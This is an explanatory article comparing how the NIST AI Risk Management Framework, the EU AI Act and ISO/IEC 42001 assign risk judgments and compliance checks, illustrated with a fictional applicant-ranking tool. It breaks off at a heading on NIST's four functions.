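# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001: what each requires and what each leaves to self-assessment

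## The three documents and the ways an organisation's claims can be checked

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 are three documents on how organisations should govern artificial intelligence. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from a US government agency. The AI Act is a European Union law that also binds companies based elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, a set of requirements that an organisation can choose to adopt and that an outside auditor can certify it has met. The three overlap a good deal. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) found risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers in all of them. They differ in how much an organisation may decide about itself, and "self-assessment" covers several decisions that different people can make.

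### Where the documents come from and whom they bind

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, to develop a framework for managing AI risks. NIST worked on the text for 18 months with organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, more than 240 of them according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Using it is voluntary, and NIST neither inspects nor certifies the organisations that do.

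Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight when a statute refers to it. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act let a company rely on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 for an affirmative defence, which is a ground for escaping liability even when the other side proves its facts. That legal weight ended when Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. How much this will change the passages on harmful bias is unclear until NIST publishes the new text.

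The European Commission proposed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) in 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a compromise that December. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the compromise on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Official Journal published the final text on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, without national legislation.

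The AI Act's rules begin to apply in stages after its entry into force. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in producing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that were to supervise and assess.

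ISO/IEC 42001 comes from outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through technical committees in which national standards bodies take part. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence prepared this one, and they published it in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023). IEC (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for managing AI across an organisation. Any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services can adopt it, and adoption is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it. Dhiman lists accredited certification and market and contractual pressure as its means of enforcement. The NIST framework and the EU AI Act are free to read, but national standards bodies sell copies of ISO/IEC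 42001.

### One hiring tool under three documents

A fictional company in the United States makes a tool for ranking job applicants and sells it to employers in Germany and Texas. The tool compares each applicant's CV with the job description and with records of past hiring, then produces a score and a ranked list. Recruiters start from the list but can overrule it. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the AI Act, describes almost the same tool, including an output such as the top five candidates. The Commission worries that such a tool could exclude women or men, or people with disabilities, or rank them lower than they deserve.

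The NIST framework covers how the company handles that risk. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, the company assigns responsibility for risk, works out where the tool could do harm and to whom, measures the risk, and acts on what it finds. The guidance is the same whether the buyer is in the United States or the EU.

The EU AI Act focuses on the tool itself, as a product sold for a particular purpose. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". That makes the ranking tool a high-risk AI system, the category that carries the Act's main duties. Each company's duties depend on its role. The US company is the *provider*, which Article 3 defines as the one that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A German employer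 that uses the tool is a *deployer*. If a German reseller brought the tool into the EU under the American brand, the reseller would be an *importer*.

The EU AI Act can apply to American companies. Under *Article 2*, it covers a provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. It also covers deployers abroad when their system's output is used in the EU. An employer in Texas that uses a tool to rank applicants for jobs in Texas is outside the Act, but the Act would apply if the employer used the tool's rankings to fill posts at a branch in Munich.

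ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's *management system*, not for the tool or its sale. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation pursues its aims. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page contrasts this with an examination of specific AI applications. A certificate for the American company would therefore concern how it runs its AI work in general. The German employer could also seek a certificate, since the standard is for users of AI as well as makers, but that certificate would concern only the employer's own organisation.

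A certificate under the standard therefore cannot establish whether the tool meets the AI Act. An auditor can find that a company has a sound procedure for testing its products without finding that any particular product passed. Dhiman calls confusing certification with compliance "a category error with liability consequences". His article is a conceptual comparison by a technical programme manager and has no field data on how companies behave, but this point doesn't need such data because it follows from the texts of the standard and the Act.

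The three documents define "risk" differently. In the EU AI Act, it is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. NIST combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. In ISO/IEC's standard, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", again in either direction, so the chance of winning more German customers than planned would count. The practical difference is who estimates the risk. EU lawmakers listed high-risk uses in advance, including recruitment, while a company following NIST estimates the risk of its own tool in its own setting. The ranking tool could therefore be high-risk under EU law even if the company measures only a modest remaining risk. Dhiman advises organisations to record both results and not let the favourable one displace the legal one.

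### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary for checking claims comes from trade in ordinary goods. Its central term is *conformity assessment*, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. Neither definition implies that an outsider carries out the assessment.

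Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses a painted toy to explain independent testing, and the same example can illustrate the other kinds of check. Suppose the law limits the amount of heavy metal in the paint. If the manufacturer tests the paint in its own laboratory, that is *first-party assessment*, and if it then states in writing that the toy meets the limit, the statement is a *declaration*. If a chain of shops tests a sample before placing a large order, that is *second-party assessment*, because the chain has an interest in the toy as a buyer. If a laboratory that belongs to neither of them and has no interest in using the toy does the test, that is *third-party assessment*.

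A test result from the outside laboratory is not yet a certificate. *Certification* requires an independent body to decide that the toy meets the requirements and to issue a statement to that effect. How does anyone know that the body is any good? That is the purpose of *accreditation*, in which a further body attests that the certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial and works consistently. The accreditor looks at the laboratory and never at the toy. (Auditors who certify AI management systems have accreditation rules of their own.)

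All of this can happen before a toy reaches a shop, but *market surveillance* comes later. The European Union (2024), in its general law on product checks, defines it as the work that public authorities do to ensure that products comply with EU requirements and to protect the public interest behind those requirements. For example, an inspector might take the toy off the shelf, have the paint analysed and get the toy removed from sale. The AI Act gives this job to authorities in each member state.

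Several of these terms can mislead if read in their everyday sense. When a manufacturer hires a consultant to audit its factory, ISO/IEC still classes the audit as first-party if the consultant works on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control. The word "independent" is also weak evidence of a third-party audit, because ISO/IEC's AI standard defines an audit as an "independent" process and expressly includes internal audits. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A laboratory that earns most of its income from one toy company may be free of that company's control and still have a reason to please it.

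ISO/IEC groups regulators with the second parties, on the grounds that they represent the people who use the product. For judging AI rules, it is clearer to separate regulators from customers, because a customer who dislikes a test result can only refuse to buy, while an authority has legal powers over everyone's purchases. The word "surveillance" also has two meanings. Certifiers use it for the repeat checks that keep a certificate valid, but it can also mean official inspection of products on sale.

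The AI Act adds the term *notified body*, meaning a third-party assessor that a member state has formally put forward to carry out assessments under EU law. Some AI systems will carry the CE mark, which is also found on toys and electrical goods. Under the Act, the provider uses the mark to indicate that its system conforms, so the mark alone does not show that a notified body was involved.

Checks differ in what they examine as well as in who carries them out. A body can certify a toy, the quality management of the factory that makes it, or the competence of individual people. Certifying the factory's quality management does not certify the toy, since a well-run factory can still produce a badly painted one. Even a certificate for the right object has limits, because a statement of conformity, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, conveys assurance but does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

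### Four questions in place of one

In the strict sense, an organisation assesses itself when it judges its own compliance and acts on the result with no outside check beforehand. The toy manufacturer with its own laboratory does exactly that. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that the manufacturer makes its own rules. It did not choose the limit for heavy metals, and an inspector may yet test the toy. To say how far a set of rules relies on self-assessment, one has to ask four things:

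1. Who decides whether the rules apply, and how much risk is acceptable?
2. Who writes the detailed test of compliance?
3. Who checks before the product or system goes into use?
4. Who can act afterwards?

For the toy, lawmakers answer the first question and public inspectors answer the fourth. A standards committee may well have written the test method. The manufacturer judges itself only on the third question.

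The hiring tool faces different checks under each document. Suppose that the American company follows the NIST framework for its sales in Texas. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk that an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST expects organisations to follow any laws and sector rules that set such limits, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist. The company therefore decides, within the law on discrimination, how far the rankings of men and women may diverge before it holds back a release. It also chooses the measurements and carries them out. Nobody enforces the framework, although other US law may apply to the tool. The only outside check likely before the tool is used is a second-party one, in which the employer in Texas can ask to see the results before it signs.

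A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 changes the answer to the third question, because an independent auditor now examines the company. The first question stays largely with the company, so much of what the auditor checks it against is its own work. The company must "determine the boundaries and applicability of the AI management system", which means that it decides what the auditor will examine. It also writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the measures it uses against its risks and justifies the ones it leaves out. The standard includes a reference list of such measures, but the company need not adopt them all and may add its own.

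Under the AI Act the pattern can be the reverse. The provider of a recruitment tool may check its own system before selling it in Germany, which is self-assessment in the strict sense, but it does not decide whether recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Having outsiders check a system before use and having outsiders set the rules are separate safeguards, and a company can face one without the other.

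The fourth question concerns powers, and "withdrawal" means different things in ISO/IEC's vocabulary and the EU AI Act. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a certifier withdraws its own statement. The company loses its certificate and may lose customers, but it can go on selling the tool. In the Act, withdrawal means keeping the system itself from reaching the market. A recall goes further and covers copies that employers already have. The provider takes them back, or someone takes them out of service or disables them.

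## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure where AI might mislead people, and places few requirements on most other systems. A system can have duties under two of these four tiers. For example, a high-risk system that chats with people must also make clear that they are dealing with a machine.

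### The four tiers

Article 5 bans the sale and use of AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or social situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans certain kinds of social scoring, predictions of crime based solely on profiling, the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, and systems that infer people's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. The ban closest to recruitment is on using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If the maker of the applicant-ranking tool added a feature that scored how enthusiastic candidates looked in video interviews, the tool could move from the high-risk tier to the prohibited one.

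The Digital Omnibus on AI added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A user breaks either ban only by using a system to produce such material. A provider breaks it by intending a system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. So even a prohibition can leave a provider to make the initial judgment of whether its own safeguards are good enough.

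An AI system can be high-risk under Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and access to essential services. For these uses, purpose matters more than technology. In its examples, the European Commission leaves out software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, although the software may compare the same CVs with the same job descriptions as a tool that ranks applicants. Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, but the Commission did not extend that exemption to the applicant-ranking tool.

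The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines explaining the classification. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May and took comments until 23 June.

Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people who are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deep fakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not apply to the ranking tool, which only scores and sorts, but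 it would apply to a chatbot that asked applicants screening questions.

The Act adds few requirements for other AI systems, such as spam filters or programs that book meeting rooms. Providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's understanding of AI, and other laws, including data protection law, still apply. A separate chapter sets out duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.

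### What a high-risk system must meet

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider must ensure that its system meets them before it goes on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with the July changes marked. Most of the articles contain a word such as "appropriate" or "sufficiently", and someone has to decide what it means for each system.

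Article 9 requires a *risk management system*, a documented routine that the provider repeats throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adds what it learns from systems already in use. The provider first reduces each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then controls what it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the ranking tool, the company might stop the model from using employment gaps, which can stand in for maternity leave, then add an alert for lopsided shortlists and explain the remaining weakness in the manual.

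The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. Suppose the company decides that women's chance of reaching the shortlist must be at least 80% of men's. In the test, 20 of every 100 men and 14 of every 100 women reach it. The ratio is 70%, so the tool fails. Because the company had to set the threshold before the test, it cannot choose one to fit the result. But the company still decides what the threshold is, since the Act requires only that thresholds be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

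Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The text doesn't specify who judges this, so in practice the provider does so first. The article also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through development, design or technical information. A company that interprets "reasonably" narrowly will have fewer risks to assess.

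Legal scholars have looked to older principles for a firmer standard. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of risk to the EU principles of precaution and proportionality. It also draws on ALARP, a rule from safety regulation that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, an engineer keeps reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A provider can use this rule to argue for its decision, but it needs some way to weigh money against, say, a qualified applicant's lost chance of an interview.

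Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train and test its system. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must record where the data came from, state what it assumes they measure, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. It must also account for where customers will use the system. If the American company trained its tool on hiring records from the United States, the tool may misread a German vocational qualification, and the company would have to find and address that gap before selling to German employers.

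Testing for bias can require information that companies are normally barred from using, such as applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities. Article 4a lets the provider process such data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. The provider makes the initial judgement that no other data would suffice. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, record its reasons for using them, pass them to no one else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

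Article 11 requires *technical documentation*, a file that shows how the system meets the requirements. The provider must complete it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file is meant for authorities and notified bodies, and the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically so that people can later trace how it operated. For the ranking tool, useful logs might show which version of the model scored an applicant and whether a recruiter changed the order. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the company must decide which events are relevant to the risks of its own tool.

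Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer. The provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups "when appropriate". Whether a German employer learns that the tool is less accurate for older applicants could depend on that qualifier. The article does not entitle applicants to a copy of the instructions.

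Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is running. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to take. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A button that lets a recruiter reorder a ranked list of candidates might satisfy part of this, but a recruiter who sees only the top five names can't easily notice that the sixth deserved an interview. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider must decide how much of the ranking, and of the reasons behind it, to show.

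Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure for any of them. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, which at least lets customers compare products. For a hiring tool, even the choice of metric is contestable. The company could measure how often the ranking agrees with experienced recruiters, or how well highly ranked people later perform in the job, and a tool could do well on the first measure by copying the recruiters' prejudices. If the system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased output becomes input for later decisions. The provider must also defend the system against inputs designed to make it err, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs the model to award full marks.

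### The provider's organisation

Article 17 requires a provider to have a *quality management system*, a set of written policies and procedures for the whole organisation, so that its practices don't slip after it first meets Articles 9 to 15. The system covers design, testing, data handling, risk management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and it assigns responsibility for each to managers and staff. It also includes a plan for complying with the Act and handling changes to the AI system. The provider can scale its procedures to its size, as long as it keeps the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. In a company of twelve people, one person might approve the data sets and test reports that separate departments would handle in a large company, but both companies need written procedures.

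*Post-market monitoring*, under Article 72, requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use after the sale, to see whether anything needs correcting. For the ranking tool, this could mean asking German employers how often recruiters overrule it and checking whether the gap between women's and men's scores is growing. The provider then uses the findings in its risk management system. If it has reason to think that the tool breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate.

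Every monitoring system needs a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act gave the Commission the power to impose a common template. The Digital Omnibus replaced that power with a request for the Commission to issue guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The EU defended this change in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, as giving providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change also gives providers more say over what they look for and may make different companies' plans harder to compare.

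Before the first sale, the provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Because the ranking tool's maker is outside the EU, it must also appoint, in writing, an *authorised representative* in the EU. The representative verifies that the declaration and the technical documentation exist, keeps copies for the authorities and answers their questions. If the representative has reason to think the maker is breaching its duties, it must end the arrangement and tell the market surveillance authority. A German reseller that imports the tool must make its own checks, mostly that the right documents and markings are there.

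### What the employer has to do

The German employer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. It must also immediately report any "serious incident", which includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Rankings that unlawfully disadvantage women could therefore trigger this duty.

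Article 26 lets the employer organise its own staff and resources for oversight, so the employer decides how many recruiters review the rankings and how long they spend on each. One recruiter with the right training and 900 applications to review by Friday might satisfy the wording without providing much oversight.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, applies this duty to systems for recruiting and evaluating applicants. On that reading, a German company would tell its works council before switching on the ranking tool. The employer must also inform the applicants, because the tool helps make decisions about them.

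Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems in Annex III. A city hospital that bought the ranking tool would have to describe which groups the tool might harm, how staff would supervise it and what would happen if something went wrong, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. An ordinary private employer that buys the same tool does not have to do this assessment.

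An employer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer can easily do the last of these by accident. For example, if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants, it may take on all the provider duties, from risk management to the declaration. The chatbot's maker normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

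### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The final regulation bears the date 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The timetable for the tiers now looks like this:

| Date | What applies from then |
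|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
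| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The ranking tool's maker therefore has until 2 December 2027 to meet its requirements, and its German customers have until the same date to prepare for theirs. Some companies may never have to comply, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained this exemption, but the amendment moved the cut-off. The European Union explained in a recital that one lawful sale before that date covers later copies of the same type and model.

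If the American company makes its first German sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to new employers in 2029 without meeting Articles 9 to 15. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so those employers are also exempt from Article 26. The exemption ends if the tool's design changes significantly, and the company is the first to judge whether retraining the model on new hiring records counts as such a change. For tools intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 regardless, but no such date applies to private employers.

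The AI literacy duty is now weaker. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. An employer that gives its recruiters an hour's training on the ranking tool can now much more easily argue that it complies, whether or not the recruiters understood the training. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

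Smaller firms also gain simpler paperwork. The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises simplify their technical documentation, using a form that the Commission is to design. The amendment extends this to *small mid-caps*, the next size up. Notified bodies must accept the form. The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before. In principle, the AI system itself must meet the same requirements whatever the size of its maker.

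Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. Under the original text, the maker of a factory robot with an AI safety component would have had to follow both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The maker will now follow the machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers told the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, so the effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. For other products in Annex I, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where the product law already protects people equally well.

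### The dispute over the amendment

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment did too little to fix an Act that overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups think the EU's deregulation drive goes too far, while industry finds it too slow. That drive also includes changes to data protection law, so the report is weak evidence of what the groups think about particular amendments to the AI Act.

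The text supports Raposo on the content of the high-risk requirements. Osborne Clarke marks no change to the wording of Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 or 15. The main change to Article 10 was to move its rule on sensitive data to Article 4a, where it now also covers deployers and other AI systems. The amendment also extended the simplified documentation in Article 11 to small mid-caps. A provider that found "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" accuracy too vague in 2024 will face the same words in December 2027, after a sixteen-month postponement (Raposo counts seventeen).

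Giving providers extra time means less protection for the people their systems assess. Articles 9 to 15 would have protected German applicants from August 2026, but applicants must now wait until the end of 2027. Data protection and discrimination law cover them in the meantime, but the AI Act's duties to test the tool for bias and to tell applicants about it do not yet apply.

Lawmakers maintained that they had not reduced the level of protection. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they feared higher costs and uneven application if the duties began anyway. That is a fair reason for a delay, since companies without a standard to follow would have had to guess what many of the open-ended terms required. But it is a poor reason for the later cut-off, which lets systems launched during the delay escape the duties indefinitely and gives companies a reason to launch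 early and then leave the design unchanged. A competitor that brings a similar ranking tool to Germany in January 2028 will have to examine its data for bias, while the company that made its first sale two months earlier will not. On this point, the critics who call the amendment a loss of protection have the better case, even though its two new prohibitions protect people in other ways.

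## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask for

"Requirement" can mean a legal duty, a condition for a certificate or a recommended outcome. The AI Act imposes legal duties. From December 2027, a company that launches a new ranking tool in Germany without examining its data for bias will be breaking the law. ISO/IEC 42001 sets conditions for a certificate. A company that fails to meet them commits no offence, but it can't truthfully claim to conform to the standard. The NIST framework describes recommended outcomes, and a company may pursue all, some or none of them.

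All three documents include monitoring after the sale, but the consequences of skipping it differ. Suppose the American company never checks how its tool performs once German employers are using it. That will be a breach of Article 72 of the AI Act, and the authorities can act on it. It is also a *nonconformity* (a failure to meet a requirement) under clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001, which the company must correct to get or keep a certificate. The company also falls short of the NIST outcome that a system's behaviour is "monitored when in production", but the framework sets no consequence for that.

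The wording of each text suggests how binding it is. The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both use "shall" for requirements, and ISO's drafting rules reserve "should" for recommendations. The NIST framework describes its outcomes in the present tense, as if an organisation had already achieved them.

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If a German employer requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a purchase contract, the company selling to it breaks the contract if it loses the certificate. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, so a government supplier may not feel free to ignore it.

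### Clauses 4 to 10 of the ISO standard

The core requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. As Dhiman notes, the standard shares its structure with ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company certified to either can therefore extend its existing procedures to AI. The clauses follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organisation plans its work, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

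Clause 4, on the organisation's context, requires the company to identify what affects its AI work, such as the laws of the countries where it sells, and who has an interest in that work. The company must also determine its own role. The standard's roles include AI provider, producer, customer, partner and *subject*, meaning someone an AI system affects. For the ranking tool, the American company is both producer and provider, the German employer is a customer, and the applicants are subjects. The company then sets the scope of its management system.

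Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out and assign responsibility for it. Clause 6 covers planning, including the risk assessment, the impact assessment and the choice of controls. It also requires the company to choose its own objectives for its AI work and plan how to reach them. One objective might be to halve, within a year, the number of German qualifications that the tool misreads.

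Clause 7, on support, covers staff competence, awareness of the policy, communication and document control. Under clause 8, the company must carry out its plans and repeat its risk and impact assessments at set intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Clause 10 requires the company to correct nonconformities and keep improving the system.

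A complaint can show how the later clauses work together. Suppose several German hospitals complain to the company that its tool ranks nurses who trained in Poland too low. The company's monitoring should pick up the pattern. If support staff dismissed the first complaints, an internal auditor might find that nobody had told them where to send such reports. Senior managers would consider the finding at their next review, and the company would have to look for the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. But no clause states how accurately the tool must rank nurses. Dhiman observes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law.

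### The risk assessment and the impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments that are easy to confuse. The *AI risk assessment* starts from the organisation's objectives and identifies what could help or hinder them. The *AI system impact assessment* starts from the people and societies that a system may affect. For example, if a company's system ranks job applicants with a bias against women, the company could lose customers and be sued, and a qualified woman could miss out on an interview. The company would be most likely to notice the risk of a lawsuit in the risk assessment and the missed interview in the impact assessment.

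To assess risks, the company first sets criteria for which ones are acceptable. It then identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the results with its criteria. The method must give comparable results when repeated. Many organisations use a simple score, such as likelihood multiplied by severity. If the company rates the likelihood of biased rankings at 3 out of 5 and the severity at 4, the risk scores 12. With a limit of 10, the company has to act. If better training data brought the likelihood down to 2, the score would fall to 8 and the company could accept the remaining risk. The standard prescribes neither the scale nor the limit, so a company with a limit of 15 could have accepted the original risk.

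Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact on individuals, groups or society. A tool that affects people's access to work is one of them. The company has to consider the tool's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, in the places where customers will use it. Applicants with gaps in their CVs might rank too low. A recruiter might treat the ranking as final and never open an application below number 20. If hundreds of companies buy the same tool, they may all turn down the same person for the same bad reason, and no single employer would see the pattern.

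The company must document the results of the impact assessment and consider them in the risk assessment. Without this requirement, harm to applicants might count only to the extent that it also hurt the company. But the company still decides how much weight to give that harm in the risk score, and the standard doesn't generally require it to publish the assessment.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detailed advice on impact assessments. It covers when to carry one out, whom to involve and what to record, including the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects, its likely benefits and harms, and how it might fail. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an organisation can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it.

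### The 38 controls and how to leave one out

A *control* is a measure, such as a rule, a check or a record, that an organisation uses to deal with a risk. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Giving staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documenting the data, tools and people a system depends on |
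| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals and groups |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose |
| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to a system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocating responsibilities between companies |

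Annex B gives guidance on each control under a matching number, so B.7.4 explains control A.7.4, on data quality. Annex C lists typical sources of risk, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes, and Annex D discusses using the standard in different sectors.

The company starts from its own risk assessment, decides what to do about each risk and works out which controls it needs. It then compares its list of controls with Annex A to see whether it has overlooked any. It records the outcome in the statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. Finally, the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

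The usual grounds for leaving out a control are that the risk assessment found no need for it or that no law or other external rule calls for it. If the company trains its own model and buys no data or AI components, it could leave out the control on suppliers and give that reason in the statement. If it later switches to a model licensed from another company, the reason no longer holds and it has to reconsider the exclusion.

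The company would have a weaker case for leaving out control A.5.5, on assessing effects on society. Each ranking affects only the applicants for one vacancy, but many employers may use the same tool. Leaving the control out also wouldn't achieve much, because clause 6 requires the company to consider consequences for society, and a statement of applicability can remove a control but not a clause. External law can also make a control hard to leave out. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies to the ranking tool, the company will have a hard time justifying the omission of the control on event logs.

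An outsider can therefore challenge an omission, because the company has to give a reason that can be tested. This is an advantage over a document that only invites organisations to do what they find useful. But the main ground for leaving out a control is a risk assessment that the company carried out using its own criteria. If it underestimates a risk in that assessment, it can give a consistent reason for omitting the control that would have addressed it.

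### The four functions of the NIST framework

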